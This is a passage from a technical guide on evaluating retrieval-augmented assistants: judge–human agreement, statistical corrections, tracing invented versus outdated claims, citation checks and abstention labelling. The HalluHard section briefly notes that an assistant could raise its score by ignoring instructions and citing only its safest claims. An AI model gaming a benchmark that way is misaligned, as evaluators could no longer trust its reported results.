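| Anatomy textbook | 0.954 | 0.604 | 0.901 | 0.257 | 0.917 | 0.833 |
| Social media policy | 0.954 | 0.615 | 0.931 | −0.010 | 0.952 | 0.983 |
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 0.961 | 0.749 | 0.903 | 0.303 | 0.906 | 0.889 |

The paper describes the judge's raw agreement and AC1 on faithfulness as very strong. It also notes that the judge and the annotators seldom marked the same statements as unsupported, and attributes the low kappa to the rarity of such statements. Rarity makes kappa unstable, but it can't be the whole explanation, because unsupported statements were just as rare for the two annotators, whose kappa with each other was at least 0.6 every time. For the policy document, the judge was no better than chance at finding statements that people considered unsupported. This judge might be good enough for a rough average, but it should not be used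 to find hallucinations.

It was also stricter than the annotators on the anatomy textbook but more lenient on the policy document. Using the bias measured on the textbook to correct the policy document estimate would therefore have made that estimate worse.

### When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

When a judge agrees with human raters more often than they agree with each other, developers sometimes present this as proof that the judge is as good as a person. The judge had the higher agreement in one comparison in *ragR*, where it and two annotators decided whether the retrieved passages supported each of 38 statements from reference answers. The annotators agreed with each other on 97.4% of the statements, while the judge agreed with them on 98.7% on average. These percentages imply that the judge matched one annotator on all 38 statements and the other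 on 37, so the difference comes from one statement. A judge that copied one of two raters would always have higher average agreement than the raters had with each other, unless the raters agreed completely.

On a larger sample, the pattern could mean that the judge makes fewer mistakes than the people. Suppose two people each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree with each other 68% of the time, but a judge that is always right will agree with each of them 80% of the time. However, a judge would also agree with the raters often if it shared their bias toward confident wording. Agreement figures can't distinguish between these explanations, so someone has to re-examine the evidence.

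Thakur and colleagues compared human judges with GPT-4o on 45 systems' answers about 36 topics. Most disagreements concerned partial support. The researchers then gave a set of disputed cases to another person and to a second model, Llama 3.1, and both agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge.

This is good evidence that the original human labels contained many mistakes. The second person's verdict deserves more weight than the second model's, since two language models may share biases. But this doesn't show that GPT-4o could replace people, because the recheck left out cases where GPT-4o and the human judge had made the same mistake. An evaluator should therefore recheck a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements.

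### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

If a judge's errors are known, an evaluator can correct its results. Let $\theta$ be the true share of supported answers and $q$ the share that the judge accepts. Let $s$ be the share of supported answers that it accepts, and $f$ the share of unsupported answers that it wrongly accepts. Then:

$$q = \theta s + (1-\theta) f \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

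For judge A, $q$ is 0.951, $s$ is 0.99 and $f$ is 0.60, so the correction gives a $\theta$ of 0.90 and recovers the true unsupported rate of 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with $s$ and $f$ estimated from a human-labelled sample. It also recommends a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty from both that sample and the answers that only the judge has labelled.

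The margin can be wide. Suppose people label a random 200 answers, of which 20 are unsupported, and judge A labels those and 1,000 others. The estimate of $f$ uses only the 20 unsupported answers, and dividing by the judge's gap of 0.39 magnifies any error in it. The 95% margin of error for the unsupported rate is 7.3 percentage points either way. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that additional automated judgments can't remove this uncertainty. If judge A labelled a million answers, the margin would still be 6.4 points.

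The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.2 points, so in this case the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. The correction does badly because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors, and not also to estimate the answers' error rate directly. It is more useful when people have labelled a sample chosen to contain extra errors, which can't give the error rate directly but can still show how the judge labels each kind of answer.

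With a random sample, a newer method called prediction-powered inference makes better use of the human labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons between systems. For a single rate, their formula can be rearranged as:

$$\text{estimate} = h + \lambda\,(j_{\text{rest}} - j_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $h$ is the unsupported rate that people found in their sample, $j_{\text{sample}}$ is the judge's rate for the same answers, and $j_{\text{rest}}$ is the judge's rate for all the others. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the judge's rates affect the estimate. In the example, people find 10% unsupported, while the judge flags 5% in the human sample and 4.9% elsewhere. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 10 + (4.9 − 5), or 9.9%. The judge's tendency to miss errors cancels out because it affects both rates equally. For any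 fixed weight, the estimate is right on average, even with a bad judge.

With the best weight, judge A reduces the margin of error from 4.2 points to 3.6. When the judge has labelled far more answers than people have, the share of human labels it saves is about the square of the correlation between its labels and theirs. Judge A's correlation is 0.54, so it would save about 29% of the labels. Judge B, at about 0.61, would save about 38%. An evaluator can estimate this saving from a pilot sample before deciding whether to use a judge.

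Gao and colleagues tested the method on machine translation, not on conversations, where turns may depend on each other. An evaluator should therefore sample whole conversations and calculate the margin of error from them, because treating dependent turns as independent would make the margin too narrow.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes when corrections based on a labelled calibration sample fail. They become unstable if the sample is small, especially with a weak judge. They are also biased if the labelled answers differ from the rest, or if one sample is used for several assistants and the judge makes different errors on each. A judge's errors do vary in practice, as the *ragR* judge was too strict on one collection and too lenient on another. Each assistant, each kind of document and each new version of the judge therefore needs its own labelled answers.

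All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* acknowledges. If raters miss most of the errors in assertive replies, as crowd workers did in the study by Hosking and colleagues, a corrected judge will reproduce their misleadingly low error rate with a small margin of error. An evaluator who can afford only a few hundred human labels should therefore spend part of the budget on planted errors and second opinions before paying for a larger sample.

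## Telling invented content from faithful but wrong answers

A model may invent a wrong answer or copy it accurately from an outdated page. These failures need different repairs, but they look the same to users and to raters who check only the facts. To tell them apart, raters have to label separately whether the retrieved text supports each claim and whether the claim is true, then trace where the failed claims came from.

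### Support and truth together

The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways. In the museum example, the retrieved page lists the Sunday opening time as 10:00, which was correct until the museum changed it to 11:00.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the retrieved page | "10:00", before the change | "10:00", after the change |
| Not supported by it | "11:00" | "9:30" |

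The reply "10:00" moved from the left column to the right when the museum changed its hours, even though the assistant and the page stayed the same. "Closed on Mondays" belongs in the bottom row, but a rater must check whether the museum opens on Mondays to choose its column. "I could not find this" is outside the table because it gives no opening time.

If raters judge only whether an answer is wrong, they give the same label to "10:00", which the model took from an outdated page, and "9:30", which it made up. The page's owner can correct "10:00" by updating the page, but that won't stop the model from making up "9:30". The usual remedy for invention is to tell the model to keep to the documents, but Ahmed and colleagues found that this can make it more likely to repeat errors in them.

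Suppose two assistants each make 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Of the first assistant's false claims, 80 match an outdated page and 20 have no support. Of the second's, 20 match an outdated page and 80 have no support. If raters judge only whether each claim is true, both assistants have a 10% error rate. If the owners replace every outdated page and the assistants follow the new ones, the first assistant's error rate falls to 2%, but the second's falls only to 8%.

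Asking only about support causes a different confusion, because it passes "10:00" and puts the correct "11:00" with "9:30".

The claims in the bottom right cell aren't all invented either. A false claim that the retrieved page doesn't support may come from a misread timetable, an earlier reply or an old leaflet in the model's training data. Content counts as invented only if neither the retrieved context nor any other source the rater finds supports it, so the rater has to search beyond the retrieved context.

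### Thierry Henry's job

As mentioned earlier, FiD-RAG answered one message with the outdated claim that Thierry Henry was the current manager of Monaco. Shuster and colleagues also gave that message to BART, the language model inside all the systems they rated, without retrieval. BART replied that Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams, but he is French and was born in 1977.

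Henry still had the Monaco job when the researchers copied Wikipedia, so FiD-RAG probably repeated an article that was correct when written. BART answered without an article, so its claim about England's youth teams looks invented.

The paper does not reproduce the article that FiD-RAG retrieved, so the source of the claim about Monaco is uncertain. BART had also trained on Wikipedia, and the claim could have come from that training. But without retrieval, BART got Henry's birth year and country wrong, so the retrieved article is the more likely source.

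An accurate rater would have answered yes to the researchers' hallucination question for both replies. An engineer therefore can't use FiD-RAG's hallucination rate to work out how many of the model's errors a newer copy of Wikipedia would remove.

### Tracing a wrong claim

A rater can trace a false or unsupported claim with the following procedure. "Invented" comes last because it means the rater looked for a source and found none.

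1. **Find a passage that the claim could have come from.** Search everything retrieved for that turn for the claim's names and numbers, including other ways of writing them, such as "10 am" for "10:00". If nothing turns up, go to step 5.
2. **Check whether the passage backs the claim.** If the page gives 9:30 for Saturdays and the reply gives it for Sundays, the model misread the page.
3. **Check whether the passage is about the right thing.** It may give the hours of another museum with a similar name.
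4. **Check whether the passage was current on the date of the reply.** If it was once true, it is outdated. If it was never true, the source is mistaken.
5. **Check the earlier turns.** If an earlier reply contains the claim, or a statement from which it follows, trace that statement from step 1, using the passages retrieved for that turn.
6. **Look elsewhere.** Search the rest of the document collection, the web and archived copies of likely pages.
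7. **If nothing supports the claim, label it invented** and record where you looked.

The result suggests where to begin repairs:

| Finding | Label | First thing to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The passage gives something different | Misread | The model, or how the software cuts up pages |
| The passage is about another museum but does not show it | Faithful but wrong | Question rewriting, search and passage titles |
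| The passage is outdated or mistaken | Faithful but wrong | The document collection |
| An earlier reply contains the error | Carried over | Whatever caused the earlier error |
| Only a source outside the retrieved context supports the claim | Unsupported, not invented | Search, citations and instructions about outside knowledge |
| No source turns up | Invented | The model and its readiness to abstain |

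How to classify the second row depends on the text the model was given. If the passage plainly names the other museum, the answer misrepresents it. If the software cut the passage out of a longer page and left out the name, the model could not have detected the mismatch, and its answer is faithful but wrong.

Sometimes the retrieved context contains both last year's page and a current notice. The old page supports the answer "10:00", and the notice contradicts it. The document collection still needs cleaning, but the search found the right answer and the model didn't use it. A rater who stopped at the first matching passage would miss the model's error.

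Tracing is slow, but only failed claims need it. If the evaluator checks truth only for a random sample, they must estimate the share of faithful but wrong claims from that sample, because such claims pass the support check and go undetected elsewhere.

### What raters need for each step

For the first two steps, raters need every passage retrieved for the turn, exactly as the model received it. The software therefore has to save the text of each passage with the reply, not just a link, because the linked page can change. If the museum updates its page on Friday, a rater who opens the link on Monday will find 11:00 and may conclude that the assistant made up "10:00".

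For step 3, raters need the conversation, the rewritten question that went to the search program, and the passage's title and surrounding text. For step 4, they need the date of the page, the date of the reply and some evidence of what was true that day. For step 5, they need the passages from earlier turns as well as the replies, because otherwise the trace ends at the first repetition. For step 6, they need web access and the same time limit for every claim, because raters who search for two minutes will label more claims as invented than raters who search for twenty.

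A single best-matching document, which is what Shuster and colleagues gave their raters, isn't enough to trace an error. A reply can combine facts from several documents, so if one page gives a museum's hours and another gives the ticket price, a rater who sees only the first will think the model invented the price. A rater with one document also can't see conflicts between sources, such as last year's page and the current notice. And the document that shares the most words with the reply may not contain the claim, because a long page about the museum's Sunday concerts may share more words with the reply than a short timetable does.

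Word matching is still a good way to find passages that a reply may have come from. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023) calculated the share of a reply's words that also appear in the supplied passages. Among the word-matching measures they tried, this one agreed best with human judgments of support. It can't replace a rater, since a reply that gives the wrong time may differ from the page by a single word. But software could use it to show the most likely passage first, with the others below and a search box. Raters should have to search all the passages before they can choose "no source found".

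### Separate checks of the source and the claim

An evaluator can find out why a claim lacks support by checking the cited source and its content separately, as Fan and colleagues did in *HalluHard*.

The test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on programming. Half the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. The medical questions come from guidelines published before 2023. Experts reviewed all the questions. A language model playing the user writes a follow-up after each of the assistant's first two replies. The instructions require the assistant to cite a source for each factual claim.

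The judge is a chain of programs built around GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model:

1. It extracts claims that have both a citation and some content attributed to the source.
2. It searches the web for the source, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It downloads full pages and PDF files, and keeps the most relevant 1,500 words or so.
4. It decides whether the source exists and matches the details given, and whether it contains the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

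To save money, the researchers scored 100 of the 250 conversations in each of the first three subjects and sampled five claims per reply, up to 1,500 claims per subject. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge checked for packages, installation commands and functions that don't exist. A reply with even one such error failed. The overall average therefore combines three rates per claim with one rate per reply.

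| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

GPT-5.2 ran in its reasoning mode. Newer models have replaced both GPT-5.2 and Opus, so the rates describe the assistants of late 2025. Search helped most in research and medicine. The small increases for Opus in programming and GPT-5.2 in law could be due to chance.

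On research questions, search cut the share of Opus's claims that failed the content check from 83.9% to the 29.5% reported earlier. This share overlaps with the share that failed the source check, because the judge's rules fail the content automatically when the source is wrong. Subtracting the source failures from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims with a real, correctly cited source that did not contain what the model attributed to it:

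| Research questions | Wrong or missing source | Right source without the claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

With search, GPT-5.2 rarely cited a wrong source, but it cited correct sources that didn't support its claims about as often as it did without search. A rater who checked only that each citation was genuine would have passed about 94% of its claims, while one who also read the sources would have passed about 47%.

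Fan and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from a link, so a model may have read a summary of the paper and filled in the rest. Opus cited encyclopedias more often and research papers less often than GPT-5.2, which may explain why Opus did better.

None of these figures measures how often statements are false, because the judge doesn't check whether claims are true. A reply can pass both checks by accurately citing a guideline that a health authority has since withdrawn, and a true claim fails if the wrong paper is attached. *HalluHard* therefore separates the rows of the four-cell table but not the columns. It also leaves out claims without a citation, so an assistant could improve its score by ignoring the instructions and citing sources only for its safest claims.

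The researchers ran a smaller experiment to test when models invent answers instead of abstaining. They wrote 350 short questions about obscure or made-up things, including 50 about real but little-known artworks and 50 about artworks that do not exist. Models abstained more often when the artwork or research paper was made up, and gave false answers more often when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of a real item, which makes a guess more likely to succeed. Testing only with made-up names will therefore probably underestimate how often models invent answers.

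### How well people and the judge agreed

Two postgraduate students checked the judge by independently extracting and labelling the roughly 120 claims in ten replies to research questions. The work was slow because they had to understand the cited papers first. The table compares their labels with those of three automatic judges. SAFE is an older method that reads only the short extracts on a search results page.

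| Comparison | Is the source right? | Does it contain the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| *HalluHard*'s judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge leads the OpenAI model on content by about four claims, too few to show that the judge is better. A disagreement rate of 12% also matters a lot when the hallucination rate is about 30%, because the true rate could be several points higher or lower if most of the disagreements went in one direction. The published agreement figures do not give the direction.

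The advantage of reading full text is easier to believe because the researchers examined individual cases. One claim was about how hypothetical particles called leptoquarks affect a rare decay. SAFE rejected it because the search extracts showed only that the cited paper was a general review of leptoquarks. The new judge opened the review and found a discussion of the effect. Such missing context explained half the cases in which the new judge was right about content and SAFE was wrong. Human raters who see only a search extract would face the same problem.

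For law, one person checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of those about sources and 86% of those about content. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the person was asked whether the judge was right, and Thakur and colleagues' results suggest that people who see a verdict tend to agree with it.

In some of the disagreements between the judge and the human, "hallucination" is a poor description of the failed claim because the source was real. In one case, the model gave the pages of a physics education article as 637–644. The judge failed the source because the publisher's records listed 637–645, while the human accepted it. In another, the judge could not confirm the page reference of a court decision, but a person then found it. An evaluator who wants to measure invention should use separate labels for sources that do not exist, real sources with a wrong detail,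 and sources that nobody could find.

The content check has similar borderline cases. A model cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice that teachers should help struggling pupils by asking questions, and added examples such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The judge failed the claim because the examples were not in the book, but the human raters accepted it as a fair application of her ideas. The two students also disagreed mainly about strictness. One wanted the source to contain the claim's own terms, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. The rating instructions should include examples to settle such cases. Raters could reasonably fail the Dweck claim if the reply presents the sample questions as hers, and pass it if the reply offers them as illustrations.

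### Errors carried from one turn to the next

Models differ in how often they repeat the wrong references from their first replies. On research questions, Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%), while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 and DeepSeek-Reasoner repeated 16 of 433 (both just under 4%). A low repeat rate does not show that a model is good, since DeepSeek-Reasoner had by far the most wrong references in its first replies.

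The researchers conclude that models build on their own earlier mistakes. The repetitions fit this explanation, but a model might also produce the same wrong reference twice because it learned a false association in training. A developer can test which explanation is right by correcting the first reply and asking the second question again. If the wrong reference disappears, the earlier reply caused it.

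The earlier example of an invented "9:30" shows how accepting earlier replies as evidence hides a carried error. Here it is with one more question:

| User's question | Reply | Earlier replies count as support | Traced to the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the museum open on Sundays? | "9:30" | Unsupported | Invented |
| How long does that leave before noon? | "Two and a half hours" | Supported | Carried over from an invented claim |
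| Could I see a two-hour exhibition by then? | "Yes, with half an hour to spare" | Supported | Carried over from an invented claim |

The lenient rule gives the assistant a support rate of 67%, although all three replies depend on a time it made up. The score rises the longer the conversation stays on the same subject.

*VISTA* leaves out earlier claims that failed their own check. This rule excludes the invented "9:30" but not the outdated "10:00", which passed. "Two hours" before noon would then correctly count as supported, but it would still be false. An error carried over from an earlier claim should therefore get both of that claim's labels. "Two hours" is faithful but wrong because "10:00" is, and the page is still what needs correcting.

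The evaluator also has to decide how many times to count an error that carries into later replies. A developer would count one fault in the conversation above, but the user received three misleading replies, the last of which might persuade them to set out too early. Reporting both counts avoids this choice, and the difference between them indicates how much errors spread.

Statements by the user need a different rule. If the user mentions having two children, the assistant can rely on that when it adds up ticket prices. But if the user wrongly says that the museum opens at 9:30 and the assistant repeats this as a fact, the error comes from the user's message. The assistant failed to check the time but did not invent it.

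### Right answers that do not rest on the cited source

A correct answer can also include information that the supplied passage does not support. In an example from Adlakha and colleagues, a user asked where the band One Direction is from. GPT-3.5 answered London, which was in the passage, and added Mullingar, a town in Ireland, which was not. The researchers treat the addition as correct.

They were right to rate correctness and support separately, but the two ratings covered different parts of a reply. They judged correctness only for the part that answered the question, and judged additional information only for support. A true addition and a false one would therefore both be labeled "unsupported". To fill in the four-cell table, raters have to judge the same claims for both correctness and support.

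They also limited the human ratings of correctness to replies for which the search had found the gold passage. This is worth copying because it let them attribute errors to the model and not to the search. The raters judged 961 of 1,200 such replies correct, so about a fifth were wrong even with the right passage available.

A harder case is when the cited source contains the answer but the model did not use it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have known the answer from training and then looked for a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. The reply and the citation are identical in both cases.

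Under one definition, a citation is faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This is stricter than the usual definition, which requires only support. Some systems fail the stricter test by design because they write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards.

To test for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues asked Command R+, a Cohere model trained for retrieval-augmented answering, to answer questions with citations, using five Wikipedia passages per question. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. When they asked the question again with the altered document included, the model repeated the phrase in 63–70% of cases. The table shows how often it then cited the altered document for that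 phrase.

| Document that received the phrase | Cited for it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but had not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The 57% is a rate for altered documents in one test of one model, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. It doesn't mean that 57% of ordinary citations are post-rationalised. The low figure for random documents shows that the model was not just matching words. It may have treated a relevant document that named the right penguin as support, which would be a citation error but wouldn't prove that the answer came from memory. The experiment still shows that Command R+ often cites a document for a phrase pasted into it without context, so its citations are weak evidence of where its answers came from.

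Whether an answer came from the retrieved page or from the model's training may not matter to a user with one question, if the answer is true and the link confirms it. It matters to the person who maintains the system because it determines whether a repair will work. Suppose that "10:00" matches the museum's old page, but the model's answer actually came from training. Tracing will label the answer faithful but wrong, and someone will update the page, but the assistant may still answer "10:00".

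Before starting the repair, a developer can test whether the assistant's answer comes from the cited page. Wallat and colleagues point out that if a model relies on a document, changing the relevant information in it should change the answer or make the model use other evidence. The developer could change 10:00 to 8:15 in a test copy of the page and ask the question several times. If the assistant answers "8:15", it is using the page. If it keeps answering "10:00" and citing the page, the citation does not show where the answer came from.

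### Cases that nobody can settle from outside

Raters who see only the conversation and the retrieved passages can't run that test, so some of their labels will remain uncertain. If "10:00" appears in both the page and the model's training data, or in two retrieved passages, raters can't tell from the reply which source the model used. The correct answer, "11:00", could reflect knowledge or a lucky guess. When a wrong reference appears twice, the second could be a repetition of the first or a new mistake.

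Raters also can't be certain that an answer was invented. The model may have learned "9:30" from a web page that has since disappeared, in which case it repeated outdated information rather than making something up. An exhaustive search can make this unlikely but can't rule it out, because outsiders seldom know what the training data contained. A careful evaluator will therefore define "invented" as "no source found" and report where and how long raters searched. If a live product hides its retrieved passages, raters may be unable to complete even the first step of the trace.

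Access to the system settles only some of these cases. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that adding text to the documents may change how the model reaches its answer, so a test on altered documents is imperfect evidence about the original reply. They suggest also examining the model's internal states, which is a job for researchers rather than raters.

A practical approach is to give raters an "origin unclear" label and report a range. Suppose raters trace 100 false claims and find that 55 match an outdated or mistaken passage, 30 have no source they can find, and 15 remain unclear. The share with no known source is then between 30% and 45%. That range is narrow enough for an owner choosing between updating the documents and replacing the model to start with the documents. If 40 claims had been unclear, it would have made sense to rerun some of those questions with edited pages first.

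## Recognising when an assistant has declined to answer

Raters can check a claim for support, truth and origin, but an abstention contains no claim about the subject, so they first have to decide whether the assistant declined to answer. This is easy when the whole reply is "I could not find this". But many replies combine a refusal with other material, and the evaluator has to choose a rule for labelling them.

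Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, describe such a reply from a system that answers questions about Korean policy reports. When they asked for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for demand-responsive buses, the system replied that the material did not state the figure, then described what the city had spent on its ordinary buses in 2019 and 2020. Raters could reasonably disagree about whether this is a refusal, because the system reported that the figure was missing but still told the user how much Cheongju had spent on buses.

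Researchers also define abstention differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test that combines 20 datasets, counts any reply that refrains from answering directly as an abstention. It instructs a model judge to accept clarifying questions, corrections of the user's assumptions and some answers with caveats. This is broader than the definition given earlier, which excludes any reply that goes on to answer.

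### Six kinds of reply

Suppose the museum introduced an evening tour last month, but the assistant's documents are a year old. They explain where to buy tour tickets but do not mention an evening tour. A user asks, "When does the evening tour start, and where do I buy a ticket?"

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Full abstention | "I could not find any information about an evening tour." |
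| Partial answer with a stated gap | "The front desk sells tour tickets, but I could not find a starting time for the evening tour." |
| Refusal followed by an answer | "My sources do not mention an evening tour. It starts at 18:00." |
| Hedged answer | "It probably starts at 18:00, but I'm not certain." |
| Question back to the user | "Do you mean the tour of the paintings or the tour of the garden?" |
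| Premise denial | "The museum does not offer an evening tour." |

The partial answer is probably the most useful of the six, but a form with only a yes-or-no question about whether the assistant abstained can't record both that it gave correct information about tickets and that it admitted the time was missing.

A hedged answer and a refusal followed by an answer both leave the user expecting a tour at 18:00. In the first, the assistant expresses doubt about the time, while in the second it admits that it has no source for the time but still says 18:00.

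A clarifying question is the right response when the user's question is underspecified, but here the documents contain no starting time for any tour the user might mean. The premise denial resembles a refusal because it gives no time, but it makes a false claim.

Assistants also decline for reasons other than missing information, such as a rule against giving legal advice. Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *FATHOMS-RAG* that their automatic classifier does not separate these refusals from the rest. Raters should label these refusals separately, because they don't show whether the system recognised a gap in its knowledge.

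### Refusals that come with other information

Khoeurn and colleagues sorted replies into clean refusals, hedges and answers. Their "hedge" is a reply that admits evidence is missing and then gives nearby or insufficient information, as with the Cheongju buses. The hedged answer in the table is different because it expresses doubt without admitting that evidence is missing.

One study compared MARO, which uses five language-model agents to plan, search, draft, combine and check, with a simpler system that searches once and writes one reply. Each system responded to the same ten unanswerable questions three times.

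| System | Clean refusals | Hedges | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARO | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| Simpler system | 30 | 0 | 0 |

MARO's abstention rate was 80% if hedges count as abstentions and 0% if they count as answers. The simpler system also refused about a fifth of the answerable questions, so it is less ideal than it looks here.

A script labelled a reply as a clean refusal if it contained the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" and was shorter than 400 characters. It labelled longer replies with that phrase as hedges, along with replies that contained any of seven other phrases about missing information. Anyone can repeat this procedure exactly, but it makes predictable mistakes. The script can label a short reply that refuses and then gives a wrong figure as a clean refusal, and it labels a long-winded refusal that adds nothing as a hedge.

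Six reviewers gave 80 verdicts on whether replies to the unanswerable questions were refusals, and the script agreed with 67 of them. A model judge agreed with only 45. But the script had labelled all of the simpler system's replies as clean refusals and none of MARO's, so the check mainly shows that the script could tell two very different styles of reply apart. No person checked the boundary between hedges and answers.

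### Denying that something exists

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a test that counts premise denials separately from abstentions. Its questions concern the video game *Minecraft*, which regularly gains new items and creatures. The researchers copied the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 and let the assistants search only that copy. A language model wrote 700 answerable questions from the copy and 300 unanswerable ones from pages created later. A second model checked every question against the copy. The researchers then read all the unanswerable questions and replaced 21 that were malformed.

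The assistants could also use what they had learned in training, so the researchers had to check whether any already knew the new facts. Without retrieval, the best model answered only 19.8% of the unanswerable questions correctly. It was presumably guessing from how older items work, because its published knowledge cut-off was June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. The other models did no better than these guesses, which suggests that they had not learned the new pages either.

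Each question starts with a short scenario that leads the search towards related old pages. In one, a player is riding a horse and asks how many armor points copper horse armor would provide. The answer is four, but the wiki had no page on copper horse armor until July 2025. The old pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Three models replied as follows:

| Model | Reply | Label |
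|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | The context does not contain the answer, and the model would need to know whether copper horse armor exists | Abstention |
| Qwen3 32B, with thinking | Copper horse armor is "not a recognized item in the game", so it provides 0 points; golden horse armor provides 7 | Premise denial |
| Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval | Copper horse armor provides 8 points | Answer |

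"Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before replying. Only Gemma's reply counts as a correct abstention. Qwen denied that the item existed without evidence for this. Its sources did not mention the item, but such sources may be older than the item, as they were here. A denial also tells a player who has the item that they are mistaken, and this one included a wrong number. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro would not count such a denial as an abstention even if it were true, because the model could not have known.

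When a question does rest on a false assumption, though, the best response is to correct the assumption. Kirichenko and colleagues count "Leopards don't have wings" as an appropriate abstention when a user asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. An assistant can make that correction from common knowledge, but it can't tell from an old wiki what is in the game today.

Raters can treat a denial as a claim and check both its support and its truth. For example, "The museum does not offer an evening tour" is faithful but wrong if the retrieved page states that all tours take place in the morning and the museum has since added an evening one. The denial is unsupported if the page gives no indication of whether there is an evening tour.

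### How the rule changes the findings

The researchers tested 27 models. They ran 13 of these both with and without thinking, which made 40 configurations. Each configuration answered every question without retrieval, with one search that returned five passages, and with the option to request up to two more rounds of searching.

One search significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions (97.3%, up from 90.6%), so they had not simply become less likely to answer. Allowing further searches significantly lowered the abstention rate in 30 configurations and raised it in none. Average accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%.

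For example, GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the wiki copy was made. It correctly abstained after one search, but after further searches it found a page about the Magma Cube and answered as if the two creatures were the same. The larger number of passages may explain part of the overall decline in abstention. When the researchers gave 11 models ten passages at once instead of five, the average abstention rate fell from 56.8% to 51.7%.

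Removing the scenarios also raised the average abstention rate for ten models from 50.9% to 57.4%. A test without scenarios could overstate how often an assistant abstains in conversation.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro then repeated the analysis with a lenient rule that counts premise denials as abstentions:

| Result | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate without retrieval | 17.1% | 49.5% |
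| Average rate with one search | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| Average rate with further searches allowed | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Configurations that one search significantly improved | 38 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Configurations that further searches significantly worsened | 30 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Average effect of thinking, without retrieval | −14 points | +1.9 points |
| Correlation with a model's release date, with one search | −0.16, not significant | +0.47, significant |
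| Command A, with one search | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5 models, with one search | 35.1% | 73.9% |

Under both rules, one search helps and further searching hurts. Newer models look better at declining under the lenient rule, but there is no clear trend under the strict rule. The lenient rule also hides the harm from thinking, because more than half of the abstentions lost when thinking was on became premise denials. It also makes Command A and the Qwen3.5 models look equally good, although statements that the model lacked the answer were about twice as common in Command A's responses.

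The strict rule suits this test because every item in the questions exists. But the instructions did not warn the models that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge. Adding that warning might reduce denials, but the researchers have not tested this.

### How well people and judges agree

Three research groups compared a model judge's labels with human labels. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) largely followed the broad definition used by Kirichenko and colleagues.

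| | Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro | Kirichenko and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Three students | Three of the authors | One person |
| Replies labelled | 70 | 300 | 100 |
| Labels | Abstention, denial or answer | Full, partial or no abstention | Abstention or not |
| How they settled disputes | Majority vote | Discussion | Only one person labelled |
| Judge's agreement with the human labels | 96% | 88% | 84% |

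The percentages don't show which judge was best, because the replies and labels differed. Even the gap between 88% and 84% could be due to chance, since the 88% comes from just 150 replies, the half of the 300 that the researchers set aside for testing.

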